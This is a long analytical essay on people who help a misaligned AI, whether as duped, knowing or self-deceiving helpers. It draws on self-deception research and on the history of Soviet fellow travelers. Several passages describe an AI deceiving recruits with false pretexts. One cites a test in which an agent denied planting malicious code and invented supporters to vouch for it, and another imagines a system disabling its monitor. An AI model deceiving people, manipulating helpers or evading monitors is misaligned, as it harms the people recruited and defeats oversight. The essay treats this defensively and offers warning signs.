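Some jobs require people who understand what they are doing. An engineer who switches off a monitoring system knows that nobody is monitoring anymore, and a bank employee who hands over passwords knows what they open. An AI might still give them a false reason, such as a scheduled test, but they have the skills to doubt it and colleagues to ask. Dupes could therefore make up most of the helpers while a few informed insiders provide most of the important help, so the number of people in each group is a poor measure of the danger it poses.

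Deceived helpers may also find out the truth, and they have no loyalty to keep them quiet. Suppose 5% of unknowing helpers discover what they are part of, and half of those report it. Each then has a 2.5% chance of reporting, compared with the 2% assumed for people who knew from the start. With fifty such dupes, the chance that at least one reports is about 72%, against 64% for the fifty knowing helpers. Keeping people ignorant protects the plan only if few of them find out, which favors short errands over jobs that last for months. Even so, a dupe who goes to the police may have only an address and a payment record to show, and the AI may already have what it wanted.

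An AI could also ask openly for help, and it could ask a great many people at once. If one person in 10,000 would help knowingly, an AI that approached ten million people would find a thousand allies, but it would also reveal its aim to almost ten million people who refused. That would ruin a secret plan, but it would matter much less if the AI were campaigning in public, say for a law against shutting AI systems down.

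Emotional attachment might recruit people more quietly, because a companion chatbot already talks to each user alone. Krook describes how Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this "very wise", and a judge later found that its encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. But the plan was Chail's own, so his case doesn't show that an AI could recruit someone to a purpose of its own.

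Dupes might no longer be the majority if a misaligned AI could recruit many people through attachment or open persuasion, but nobody has measured how well either would work. For plans that need secrecy and a lot of ordinary labor, keeping helpers ignorant looks easier. If all we know about someone is that they ran errands for the AI, we should start by assuming they didn't know they were helping a misaligned AI.

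### When a helper should become suspicious

A dupe can stop being one before anybody tells him the truth, if he notices that something is wrong. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on their 303 postings. The rules flagged 52, of which the coders had judged 51 abusive and one harmless. This overstates how well the rules would do elsewhere, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labeling the same postings. Still, a worker can check for most of the same things, and the AISI incident suggests a few more:

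- The job involves opening an account or passing an identity check for someone else's use.
- The requester asks for a login code or supplies a password that several people share.
- The requester wants to talk or pay somewhere other than the site where the job appeared.
- The worker has to keep the job secret or pretend to be another person.
- The requester wants dozens of people for the same small task at a low price.
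- The explanation changes when someone questions it. After Demir's warning, the agent first denied that the code was malicious and later claimed to have left it in by accident.
- Strangers appear soon after an objection to vouch for the requester, and urge a quick decision.

None of these signs proves that an AI is involved or that its aims are bad, since many honest employers require confidentiality. Their absence doesn't rule this out either, because a careful planner can avoid every sign on the list. Learning that the requester is an AI is also weak evidence of bad aims, since well-behaved agents hire people too. The worker can ask which person answers for the agent, and then contact that person through a channel the agent did not supply. It also helps to examine the material itself, as Demir did with the code, because the agent could invent more people to vouch for it but could not make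 the malware harmless by arguing.

How much a warning sign should count depends on the job. A courier whose client wants to pay through a private app has reason to ask why, but little reason to suspect a plot. A software maintainer who reads a specific malware warning has to check the code before approving it. Either may still be a dupe if he asks and gets a convincing lie, but he can't simply claim ignorance if he avoids asking because he fears the answer.

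## Whether people can hide knowledge from themselves

A software maintainer who approved malicious code despite reading a warning about it may say he honestly thought it was safe. He may be lying, or he may have believed it because he deceived himself. Self-deception means forming or keeping a false belief because one wants it to be true, despite having evidence against it. If people can do this, fellow travelers are a real type, distinct from liars. Otherwise, everyone who saw the warning either knew the truth or made an honest mistake.

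### Two paradoxes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that arise if self-deception works like an ordinary lie, in which one person knows the truth and deceives another who doesn't. In the static paradox, an engineer who lies to himself about an AI would have to believe both that it is dangerous, as the liar, and that it is safe, as the victim. The dynamic paradox concerns how he could get into that state. He would need a plan to deceive himself, but he could hardly carry it out without knowing about it, and knowing about it would keep it from working. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

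Someone can deceive herself without holding two contradictory beliefs at once if she spreads the deception over time. An official who has broken the law might destroy the records, write false diary entries and count on forgetting that she did so. When investigators come a year later, she reads her forgeries and believes them. But hardly anyone goes to this much trouble, and self-deception often seems to be instant, as when a scholar decides that his article is excellent while reading the letter that rejects it.

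The philosopher Donald Davidson explained self-deception by dividing the mind. A person can believe something and also believe its opposite, as long as he never puts the two together, and Davidson thought a boundary between the two beliefs was enough to explain this. In his account, the true belief motivates the false one. A Nazi official recognizes that his work implicates him in something terrible, and that recognition gives him his reason to convince himself that it doesn't. Critics usually object that philosophers have drawn the boundary just to solve the puzzle of self-deception.

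In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre attacked the idea of a divided mind in which Freud's censor keeps unwelcome thoughts out of consciousness. He pointed out that the censor must recognize a thought in order to stop it, which leaves the puzzle of how the censor can hide what it knows from itself. He called his own alternative bad faith. In his best-known example, a woman on a first date finds that her companion has taken her hand. She leaves it there, neither accepting nor refusing, and talks about higher things, which puts off deciding what is going on. Sartre thought that bad faith starts with a decision to be content with weak reasons for whatever one would like to believe.

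### Mele's answer

Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, drops the comparison with lying. "Deceived" can simply mean "mistaken", as in "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car". He argues that the following conditions together are enough for self-deception:

1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases the way the person treats the evidence.
3. That bias produces the belief, and not through some freak chain of events.
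4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

Nothing in the list requires a plan or a hidden true belief. Mele later added that the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance he is wrong, and mistakenly thinks he has reasoned properly.

Mele describes several ways in which a wish can bias someone. Suppose the engineer hopes that his system is safe and learns that it has switched off a monitor. He might put this down to a bug, or even count it in the system's favor, as proof of how well it clears obstacles. His attention might keep drifting to the tests the system passed. He might search the archive for harmless incidents of the same kind and never open the log from the night it happened. He can do all this without ever thinking "this system is dangerous, and I must stop believing so".

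Mele's best evidence is an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine could give women a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than the men and the women who consumed little. Among the men, consumption made much less difference. When the article described only a modest danger, women who consumed a lot were as convinced as the others. The threatened readers may have looked harder for flaws, or read less carefully, but there is no reason to think they first believed the article and then talked themselves out of it.

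People sometimes believe bad news even though they wish it were false. Mele's explanation is that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would do them more harm. Someone who loves a certain chocolate will need a lot of persuading that exploited farmers produce it, because if he believed it wrongly, he would give up his favorite treat for nothing. If he takes a job promoting fair trade, he becomes easier to persuade, because he would now lose credibility by eating tainted chocolate. By the same logic, an engineer whose employer punishes false alarms will need stronger evidence of danger than one whose employer punishes silence. Critics reply that people in the same position still differ, and that Mele can't explain why one deceives himself and another doesn't.

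Another objection is that some people seem to know what they deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher and ignores an email headed "your class performance". Some philosophers think she must know that she is failing. Mele would say that suspicion is enough to explain her behavior. This is the most important disagreement in the debate for someone judging a helper, because on Davidson's view the engineer knew in some part of his mind that the system was dangerous, while on Mele's view he may only have suspected it. Mele's view is the safer default because it avoids attributing to people knowledge that nobody can find.

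### Voices and cold water

In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) counted people as deceiving themselves only if they held two contradictory beliefs at the same time, were unaware of one, and had a motive for staying unaware of it. To test for this, they played recorded voices to 60 undergraduates and asked whether each voice was their own. Some denied their own voice while their bodies reacted as if they had recognized it, for instance in how well their skin conducted electricity, which changes with sweat. In a second experiment, Gur and Sackeim first arranged for another 60 students to succeed or fail at a task. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voice, as if they wanted to avoid recognizing themselves, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices.

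The second experiment is fair evidence that a motive affected the errors. The first doesn't show that people held two beliefs, because, as Mele argues, sweating at a voice isn't the same as having a belief about it. The body may respond to a familiar sound before the person has formed any view of whose voice it is, and other psychologists found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. A newer experiment has the same weakness. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* reports that people who were unsure how well they had performed sweated more than people telling the truth and less than people lying. The researchers took this as a sign of deception, but someone who is unsure of what he is saying may be a little nervous even if he has nothing to hide.

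Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, once before exercise and once after. In between, some were told that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and others were told the reverse. Changing how long they endured the cold couldn't make their hearts healthier, but on the second try the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy. PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that 29 of them denied having tried to change it and nine admitted it. About 60% of the deniers concluded that they had a healthy heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted trying.

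This comes closer to what a fellow traveler does, since the students produced the reassuring evidence themselves and then took comfort from it. But 20% of nine people is two people, and two more comforting answers would have raised the share to 44%. Mele adds that the deniers could have been moved by a wish for good news without believing, at any level, that they were trying. A later experiment, *Effort denial in self-deception*, suggests how this could happen. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when it seemed to bear on the future quality of their skin, but their reports of effort pointed the other way. The proposed explanation is that people half believe they chose an action and half believe it happened to them, and lean toward whichever belief is more flattering.

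Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) argue in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that people can hide knowledge from themselves only when there is some room for doubt. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin found that people with self-serving tendencies cheated on math problems only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. An engineer has much more room to doubt a warning about "some anomalies in monitoring" than one that reads "the system disabled the monitor at 2:14 and then reported that it was running."

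### Test-takers who believed their own scores

The most quoted modern experiment is by Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*. In one version, described in National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves*, 76 students took a math test, and half of them had an answer key at the bottom of the page. All of them then predicted their scores on a longer test without a key. Those who had been given the key expected to get 81%, and the others 72%. When students took a second test, neither group outscored the other. In another version, students could earn up to $20 for scoring well and predicting accurately. Those who had seen the answers still predicted too high and earned less as a result, so they apparently weren't just boasting to the researchers.

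It is less clear that the students were protecting themselves from an unwelcome truth. An answer often looks obvious once seen, and that alone might lead a student to overrate what he knew.

The effect also wears off. In a 2015 follow-up by the same four researchers, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people who had used an answer key overpredicted their scores on the next two tests but not on the third. When they got another key halfway through, the overconfidence returned. If helpers are like these test-takers, someone who keeps explaining away an AI's behavior for a year, while evidence keeps arriving, must be getting new excuses or avoiding the evidence.

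Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. In *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests*, Undorf, Mah and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, with 90, 88, 102 and 214 people. People cheated in all four, but only one experiment produced the overconfidence. Across the four experiments, participants' predictions of their overall scores were about 33 times more likely if cheating had no such effect than if it had one, and their predictions about single questions were about 125 times more likely.

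A newer result goes the other way. Dolan (2025), in *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier, study finds*, describes four studies by the marketing professor Sara Loughran Dommer. In one, 204 people took a ten-question intelligence test online. The screen highlighted the right answers for one group, and 43% of that group got a perfect score, while nobody in the other group did. The group with the answers also expected higher scores than the other group did on a second test without the answers. But Dommer compared the two groups' predictions with each other, which doesn't show whose were wrong, and Undorf and colleagues found that people in their largest experiment generally predicted too low.

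Bartoš, in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 results from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate. The blog Data Colada has also questioned the data in other papers by two of Chance's coauthors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, so the independent tests matter more. The evidence suggests that people sometimes come to believe in a success they cheated for, but not dependably. A judge therefore can't assume that a helper who profited from a comfortable story had come to believe it.

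### Fooling oneself to fool others

In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers offered an evolutionary reason for self-deception. A liar may look nervous, has to keep two versions of events straight, and faces revenge if caught. A person who believes the falsehood avoids these problems and can always say he was mistaken. The theory explains why such a harmful-looking habit could have survived. Trivers writes in *Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* that an animal living alone would seem to gain nothing by misrepresenting the world to itself.

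Critics have attacked nearly every step of this theory. People are bad at spotting lies, so a liar has less to fear than von Hippel and Trivers suppose. Some data suggest that others find habitual self-deceivers less trustworthy. Not caring about the truth would work as well as self-deception, and it wouldn't distort the liar's own beliefs. Von Hippel and Trivers also think that the self-deceiver keeps the truth in his unconscious, but an unconscious belief might produce the same nervous signs that self-deception is supposed to remove. Self-deceivers also often fail to deceive anyone else.

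Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested the idea directly in *Deception and self-deception*. They gave people an intelligence test, then told a random subset that they could earn money by persuading someone, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group, with a cash incentive to be truthful. Those who expected to persuade someone were about 50% more overconfident than the rest. This supports the theory's central claim that people come to believe what they will need to convince others of, though it can't show that evolution is the reason.

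If that carries over to AI companies, an employee who has to assure customers or regulators that a system is safe is more likely than her colleagues to believe that it is. Her sincerity would then be weak evidence that she had looked at the system carefully.

### Not looking

People can distort information, by reading a report and misjudging it, or avoid it, by leaving the report unopened. The philosopher Richard Holton points out that a person who would readily admit to skipping unwelcome evidence is willfully ignorant but not self-deceived, since he is not mistaken about himself. The legal test for deliberate avoidance is called willful blindness.

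*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) studied avoidance with a game about money. In the basic version, as described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a player chooses between $6 for himself with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. Most players choose the equal split. In another version, the player knows his own payoffs but not whether the $6 choice would hurt the stranger or help her. He can click a button to find out for free. Many players didn't click, and they behaved less generously as a group. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) found the same in a double-blind experiment, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

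In another version of the 2007 experiments, two people decided, and the stranger lost out only if both chose the selfish option. Each was much more likely to choose it than someone deciding alone. The scheme with 150 phones gives every buyer the same excuse, that the outcome isn't really up to him.

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled such experiments in *Ignorance by choice*, covering 6,531 participants, 33,603 decisions and 56 separate effects. They found that 40% of people avoided information that was easy to get, and that generous behavior fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with experiments that told people the consequences. If the whole fall came from the avoiders, their generous behavior fell by 39 points (15.6 divided by 0.4). So many of the people who chose not to know would have behaved generously if someone had told them. That is a reason to tell a doubtful helper the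 facts instead of waiting for him to ask.

Vu suggests that moralizing threatens people's self-image and may drive them further into ignorance, though she adds that this needs testing. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* observes that a biased belief is much easier to keep when all of a person's peers share it. This would apply to a team that has agreed to call every odd result a glitch.

All of this evidence comes from games that strangers played for a few dollars. A person deciding whether to open a log file has more to lose by looking, perhaps a job or a friend, but also far more reason to look, and nobody knows which has the stronger effect.

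### Signs of a motivated belief

The clearest sign that people are hiding knowledge from themselves is an uneven standard of proof. An engineer might accept one passed test as proof of safety but want three independent confirmations of a failure. He can also go wrong by judging each warning alone. Suppose he starts with a 5% suspicion that the system is misaligned, then receives six independent warnings, each twice as likely if it is misaligned as if it isn't. Any one of them raises 5% to about 10%, which he may reasonably dismiss. Together they raise it to about 77%. If he weighs every new warning against the original 5%, he can keep dismissing them no matter how many arrive.

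But the calculation assumes that the warnings are independent. If one broken sensor produced all six, they are little more evidence than one warning would be, and the engineer was right to be calm. People should also want strong evidence before they start to doubt someone with a good track record. A husband whose wife has always been devoted isn't deceiving himself when he doubts the first rumor. Kunda's design suggests a better test than intuition, which is to give the same file to people with nothing at stake and see whether they need as much convincing.

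The questions a person didn't ask can also be evidence that he was avoiding knowledge, and they tend to leave a trace, such as an unread message or a declined meeting. This evidence is strongest when the question was easy and obvious and he freely asked similar ones elsewhere. An example is a software maintainer who queries every trivial change but approves without question the one that came with a malware warning. But people also fail to ask because they are busy, because the matter belongs to another department, or because they trusted a colleague who said she had checked.

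Private conduct can also contradict what someone says. Philosophers discuss a cancer specialist, Dr. Androvna, who believes that she doesn't have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually warm letters. An engineer might likewise insist that a system is harmless but keep his own files off any machine it can reach. Mele suggests that Dr. Androvna thinks there is a significant chance she is ill. Such conduct is usually evidence of no more than a suspicion, and sometimes not even that, since people buy fire insurance without suspecting that their house will burn down.

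Economists like to ask whether a person would bet on what he says. An engineer who is sure that the system will pass next month's audit should accept good odds on it, and if he hesitates, he may be less sure than he sounds. But people also refuse bets because they dislike gambling or can't afford to lose. Betting can't test whether someone believes AI will cause a catastrophe, because nobody could collect the winnings after one.

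Accepting the bet shows at best that a person means what he says, not that he handled the evidence fairly. The students who stood to earn $20 in Chance's experiment put money on their inflated predictions and lost. Some people also like to bet on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* estimates that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence in one common betting method is deliberate overstatement. Schwardmann and van der Weele used a method of this kind, so their participants may have been less overconfident than they appeared, although this doesn't readily explain the difference between the two groups.

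Investigators should look for the same signs in themselves, because people can deceive themselves even into believing things they don't want to be true. A jealous husband who dreads looking like a fool may convince himself of an affair on scant evidence. An investigator who dreads missing a traitor can convince himself of someone's guilt in much the same way.

### When self-deception is the fault

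Someone who has deceived himself about an AI didn't knowingly choose the harm, so he is less to blame than an insider who understood it and went ahead. He also deserves some credit for wanting the AI to be harmless, whereas a committed ally doesn't need it to be.

How much self-deception reduces a person's blame depends on whether he could have avoided it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that on an account like Mele's, self-deceivers are rarely responsible, because they seldom notice the bias and can't correct what they don't notice. The experiments give his argument some support. When Chance asked 36 other students to imagine having the answer key, they predicted that it would raise their score on the first test, but didn't foresee that it would inflate their expectations for the second.

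Mele and others reply that people can resist their biases, especially about matters they recognize as important. The philosopher Annette Barnes discusses a mother who convinces herself that her husband isn't abusing their daughter. Barnes says we may criticize self-deceivers for lacking courage when courage was "neither superhumanly difficult nor costly". Elizabeth Linehan argues that the duty to examine the beliefs we act on grows with the harm those actions might do to others.

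People often know that they have a motive to be biased, even though Levy is probably right that they can't observe the bias itself. A head of safety whose bonus depends on launching a system by June can know that the bonus might affect how she reads the logs, even if she detects no distortion, and she can give the logs to someone who has no bonus. If she keeps them to herself and finds nothing wrong, the self-deception is her fault. Her sincere belief that the system was safe doesn't excuse her, because that belief is what she is at fault for. A junior tester who accepted her assurance, with no access to the logs and no reason to doubt her, did nothing comparable.

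Self-deception is blameworthy in itself when the person had some warning, the possible harm was serious, and they could have made a fair check. If any of these conditions is missing, self-deception excuses the person more. A volunteer who misreads an ambiguous log late at night, with nobody to ask, has made a mistake that most people would make.

Avoidance is generally worse than distortion, because there was a moment when the person could have opened the file and decided not to. For the same reason, a judge should look at the moment when the person made the choice. The official who forged her diary is as guilty as she was on the day she forged it, even though she sincerely believes in her innocence by the time the investigators arrive.

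## What a fellow traveler is, from Trotsky to the Cold War

An engineer who explains away every warning about an AI behaves much as some Western admirers of the Soviet Union did. Their critics called them fellow travelers, a translation of the Russian *poputchik*, which means someone going the same way. The term was first an insult, then grudging praise, and later an accusation.

Karl Loewenstein's encyclopedia entry *Fellow Travelers* traces the political use of the term to Vladimir Lenin and other Bolsheviks, the revolutionary socialists who took power in Russia in October 1917. They applied it to people who agreed with socialism but not with the whole Bolshevik program. Lenin complained that such people had a weak grasp of theory and led workers away from revolution. In 1918 the Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky described the Left Socialist Revolutionaries in similar terms because their party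 had wavered over the October Revolution.

### How far will he go?

The term "fellow traveler" got its lasting sense from Trotsky's *Literature and Revolution* (1923), which applies it to writers such as the novelist Boris Pilnyak and the poet Nikolai Kliuev. In Trotsky's view, they had each accepted the revolution in their own way, but they did not grasp it as a whole, and the communist ideal was foreign to them. He said he was using the term as "the old Socialists" had.

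His portraits make the idea clearer than his definition does. Kliuev, who had the outlook of a prosperous peasant, welcomed the revolution because it abolished the nobles' estates, and he looked forward to a paradise of wheat and honey. Pilnyak admired the Bolsheviks in their leather jackets, but he thought the revolution was undoing the work of Peter the Great and bringing back seventeenth-century Russia. Trotsky thought it was doing the opposite by building industry and electrifying the country. So the revolution Pilnyak supported was largely his own invention. He also wrote about the civil war years of 1918 to 1921 as if the Red Army did not exist.

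Trotsky wrote that the question with a fellow traveler is always "how far will he go?" He thought nobody could answer it in advance, even approximately, because the answer depended less on the person's character than on how events turned out over the next decade. He guessed that Kliuev would drift away from the revolution, and he wondered whether Pilnyak might eventually turn against it. He called these writers "fools of the Revolution", but he did not accuse them of lying or of working for anyone. He thought they had mistaken the peasant's part of the revolution for the whole.

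Trotsky used the term with grudging approval, according to the historian Abbott Gleason's reference article, also called *Fellow Travelers*. The idea was that workers would one day produce their own literature, and until then Soviet literature would have to rely on sympathetic outsiders. Some of Trotsky's more radical opponents objected even to this temporary role. In 1925 the party's Central Committee declined to favor any one literary faction. Loewenstein credits the fellow travelers with the best Soviet literature of the decade.

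The tolerance did not last. By the late 1920s, groups that claimed to represent the proletariat were putting these writers under growing pressure. In 1932 a single Writers' Union replaced all independent writers' organizations. A fellow traveler could join it and obey its rules, or stop publishing. Because writers now had to support the regime in public, their support no longer showed whether they agreed with it, and they could no longer choose to support it only in part. From then on, the fellow travelers who interested Moscow were foreigners.

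### From description to accusation

The earliest English example of the term in Shapiro's *Antedating of "Fellow Traveler"* (2022) comes from a 1925 translation of Trotsky's book. By then many Western intellectuals admired the new Soviet state. Gleason describes a second, more important wave of admirers after the stock market crash of 1929, which convinced many Europeans and Americans that capitalism had failed. Their numbers rose again after 1935, when Moscow adopted the Popular Front, a policy of alliance with other parties against fascism. The French novelist Romain Rolland never joined the Communist Party, but he visited Stalin that year and kept supporting him through the purges. André Gide went to the Soviet Union as a fellow traveler but compared Stalin to Hitler after he returned to France.

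Outsiders like these were useful to the party because they seemed independent. The party ran front organizations behind the scenes. Typically, the president was a sympathizer, and the executive secretary was a party member who controlled what the organization did. J. B. Matthews, who had headed the American League for Peace and Democracy, later said that Communists had founded and dominated it. In 1937 an agent of the Communist International wrote that tens of thousands of Americans outside the party were carrying out its line, and that the party considered their work "Communist work".

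For a while Americans could still use the term neutrally. Popik's *Fellow Traveler or Fellow Traveller (Communist sympathizer)* reprints a definition from *The Nation* of October 1936, in which a fellow traveler is someone who shares enough of your aims to go part of the way with you. The magazine observed that, by this definition, both presidential candidates had fellow travelers. Less than three years later, a Republican congressman used the term to accuse the poet Archibald MacLeish of communist sympathies. In 1949 an American magazine called Albert Einstein "a dupe and a fellow traveler" for his outspoken socialism, as if the two terms meant the same thing.

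### Hoover's ladder

J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, did distinguish them in *Masters of Deceit* (1958), sorting the party's helpers into five groups, which he called areas or circles of "thought control".

| Group | Hoover's definition | Under party discipline? | Knows it is helping the party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open members | Enrolled, pay dues, usually make no secret of it | Yes | Yes |
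| Concealed members | Accept discipline but hide their affiliation | Yes | Yes |
| Fellow travelers and sympathizers | Outsiders; the former actively support the program for a time, the latter are more passive | No | Yes |
| Opportunists | Help in return for support or favors | No | Yes |
| Dupes | Do the party's work without knowing it | No | No |

Opportunists, who help knowingly but only for what they get in return, fit none of the three grades. Hoover's example is a labor leader who accepted Communist votes to win the presidency of a union council, did the party favors for a time, and then broke with it over a candidate for the school board.

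Unlike a party member, a fellow traveler isn't bound by party discipline. Hoover describes a party leader who told a member of twelve years to consider divorcing his wife, because she took up time that he owed the party. The same leader could only ask a fellow traveler for a favor and, if refused, could do little but hope to have more influence next time. Party leaders usually didn't try to recruit fellow travelers, because they were more useful outside the party.

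Hoover writes that fellow travelers "knowingly do the Party's work" but also that communist propaganda has deluded them. Both can be true if they knew whom they were helping but were wrong about what the help was for. The engineer may be in the same position, since he knows that he is keeping the system running.

A government handbook of the mid-1950s, *The Communist Party of the United States of America*, divides fellow travelers into "conscious" ones, who fully know a group's character, and "unwitting" ones, whom it calls dupes and who may have no idea that the group is communist. This leaves out the middle position of someone who had seen the evidence and talked himself out of believing it. The handbook lists nine points for judging a fellow traveler, including how many communist-controlled organizations he joined, which posts he held, how the communist press treated him and whom he knew.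 Most measure contact or activity, and only one, whether he stayed after a group's communist character became public, shows much about how he treated evidence.

### "Useful idiots" and *Mitläufer*

Nobody has traced the phrase "useful idiots" to Lenin, though many people believe he used it for Western sympathizers. Popik, in *Useful Idiot*, quotes a Library of Congress librarian who said in 1987 that the library could not find it in Lenin's published works. O'Toole (2010), in *Quote*, cites the *Yale Book of Quotations*, which calls the attribution an apparent myth.

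*Useful Idiots* (Baker, 2014) traces the phrase to June 1948, when the *New York Times* quoted an Italian newspaper, *L'Umanità*. The right-wing Socialists who owned the newspaper were mocking the left-wing Socialists for their alliance with the Communists. By 1951 an American military newspaper said that Communists used the phrase themselves, and a book on Italy, apparently from the same year, credited it to Lenin, who had died in 1924.

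Lenin might have said the phrase aloud, and a former official in Tito's government reported in 1946 that Yugoslav communists had a similar expression, which he translated as "useful innocents". But the evidence points mainly to the Communists' opponents as the source. The phrase is therefore good evidence that Lenin's enemies regarded sympathizers as fools, but poor evidence that he did.

Gleason lists the German word *Mitläufer* as an equivalent of fellow traveler, but the match is only rough. The tribunals that examined former Nazis after the war used the word for nominal supporters, who might have joined the party but had little conviction. A typical fellow traveler believed strongly in the cause without being a party member.

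### Can an AI have fellow travelers?

Soviet sympathizers differed from dupes and party members. They agreed with part of the program, took no orders, could leave when they liked, lent the cause their reputations, and noticed some facts more readily than others. An AI may have no party, program or members, so these features may not all apply to people who help one.

The idea of partial agreement applies to AI, up to a point. People can't agree with half of a program that an AI never announced, but they can do what Pilnyak did. He had not grasped the Bolsheviks' program, and formed his picture of the revolution from the parts he liked. Similarly, an engineer who watches a system find software bugs all day may come to think of it as a bug-finder and treat everything else it does as noise. Western admirers could read what the communists wanted, whereas even a misaligned AI's developers may not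 know its aim, so the engineer is more likely than those admirers to be honestly wrong.

Party discipline is less useful for grading. If an AI has no members to command or expel, none of its helpers are under discipline, so discipline can't separate fellow travelers from committed allies. A judge can look instead at how a helper responds to requests she dislikes. Suppose the chatbot asks the woman who has been spreading its texts to copy her employer's customer list. If she refuses, she is still deciding for herself, as Hoover's fellow travelers did. If she would do anything it asked, she resembles his party members, even though she never joined anything.

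Staying is informative only when a person could have left. An engineer can usually ask for a transfer or report what he has seen, though he may suffer for it. If he stays after a serious disclosure, the judge can ask how he understood it. Trotsky's caution also applies here, because a loyal temperament doesn't show what the engineer will do when the system does something worse. A judge should therefore look at what he did after each new warning.

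A supporter's good reputation is very useful to an AI that needs people to trust it. The agent in AISI's test could invent two supporters, but neither had a record that would survive checking. A respected scientist who assures a parliament that a system is harmless helps much more, and a trusted engineer who signs a safety review can have a similar effect inside a company. But many people who explain away an AI's conduct have no such reputation. A judge should therefore count the use of a respected name as a large contribution, but not as part of the definition of a fellow traveler.

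Selective attention is the trait that carries over best to people who help a misaligned AI, because it requires no organization. Pilnyak left the Red Army out of his writing, and an engineer can write a glowing report on an AI system that leaves out the night it switched off its monitor. The engineer is a fellow traveler if he had read that night's log, had good reason to worry, and found a way to discount what it showed.

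### Who was doing the sorting?

The people who defined these labels had an interest in sorting others. Trotsky was judging writers on behalf of a ruling party, and Hoover ran the agency that investigated the people he classified. Gotham (1992) analyzed *Masters of Deceit* as propaganda and identified five themes, among them "The Dupes" and "Trust the FBI". By Hoover's own figures, party membership had fallen from 80,000 in 1944 to 22,600 in 1955. Yet he argued that the menace grew as more people came to see the party as small and harmless, so he could treat even its decline as a reason for alarm. He also repeated the communist leaders' estimate that ten outsiders stood ready to help for every member, a large number that both the party and the FBI had reasons to favor.

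A more serious objection is that the label lumps together people who agreed with communists on a principle and people who served the Soviet state. Hoover says that most signers of a 1957 petition against American nuclear tests were not communists, and presents them as loyal citizens whom the party had deceived. But a person could oppose nuclear tests for her own reasons, knowing that the Soviet government opposed American ones too. Hoover also treats the Emergency Civil Liberties Committee as a front. One of its first acts was to petition against New York City's ban on suspected communist teachers, and someone could support that petition out of concern for the teachers.

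Who observers considered a fellow traveler often depended on their own politics. According to Gleason, conservatives tended to see all sympathizers as virtual fellow travelers, while liberals and leftists distinguished between the two. The liberal historian David Caute thought that most fellow travelers were naive, even deluded, heirs of the Enlightenment, and he largely avoided accusing them of treachery.

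The same confusion could arise over AI. A law professor who argues that AI systems deserve legal protection may want something a misaligned AI would also want, but that is not evidence that she is helping it. She would become a fellow traveler only if she helped a particular system and dismissed evidence about what it was doing.

AI companies would not be neutral judges of this either. A company that withdraws a popular chatbot to save money may find it convenient to say that the chatbot has manipulated the users who protest. Before accepting that claim, an outsider should ask what those users knew about the chatbot, and whether the company had told them anything they then had to explain away.

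## How Western sympathizers explained away Soviet famine and terror

Unlike Trotsky's fellow travelers, who lived through the revolution they misread, their Western successors in the 1930s misread it from abroad or from a Moscow hotel. They overlooked a famine that killed millions of people and a terror that killed hundreds of thousands more. In four cases, the written record is good enough to compare what people could have known with what they said: the journalist Walter Duranty, the playwright George Bernard Shaw, the social scientists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, and the American ambassador Joseph Davies.

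### What happened

In the early 1930s the Soviet government forced peasants onto collective farms and took so much of their grain that they starved. *The Agrarian "Strike" of 1932-33* (Penner, 1998) puts the deaths in the famine of 1932–34 at between 6.7 and 8 million. *Grains of truth* (Kurlak and Terlecky, 2018), a collection of British documents, cites research that puts the toll in Ukraine alone at about 4.5 million. The government still exported 1.73 million tons of grain in 1932 and 1.68 million in 1933, according to *The Politics of Famine* (Mace, 1988). Mace thinks Stalin meant to destroy the Ukrainians as a nation. Historians agree that there was a famine but still argue about whether this was Stalin's aim.

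The terror peaked in 1937 and 1938, when the secret police recorded about 680,000 executions. Outsiders saw it mainly through three public trials in Moscow, in August 1936, January 1937 and March 1938. Fifty-four defendants, among them some of Lenin's closest colleagues, faced charges of treason, sabotage and plotting murder, often on behalf of Germany or the exiled Trotsky, and nearly all confessed. *Diplomatic Differences* (Welch and Evans, 2023) describes how the case against them was discredited. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, condemned the trials in a secret speech in 1956, and after 1991 the party's archives documented its campaign to defame the defendants.

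### Duranty in print and in private

At the end of March 1933 Gareth Jones, a young Welshman who had advised the former British prime minister David Lloyd George, announced in Berlin that he had walked through starving Ukrainian villages. Duranty (1933) replied in the *New York Times* on March 31 with *Russians Hungry, But Not Starving*. Duranty called Jones's report a "big scare story" and wrote that bread was short and many people were dying of "diseases due to malnutrition", but that nobody was dying of starvation.

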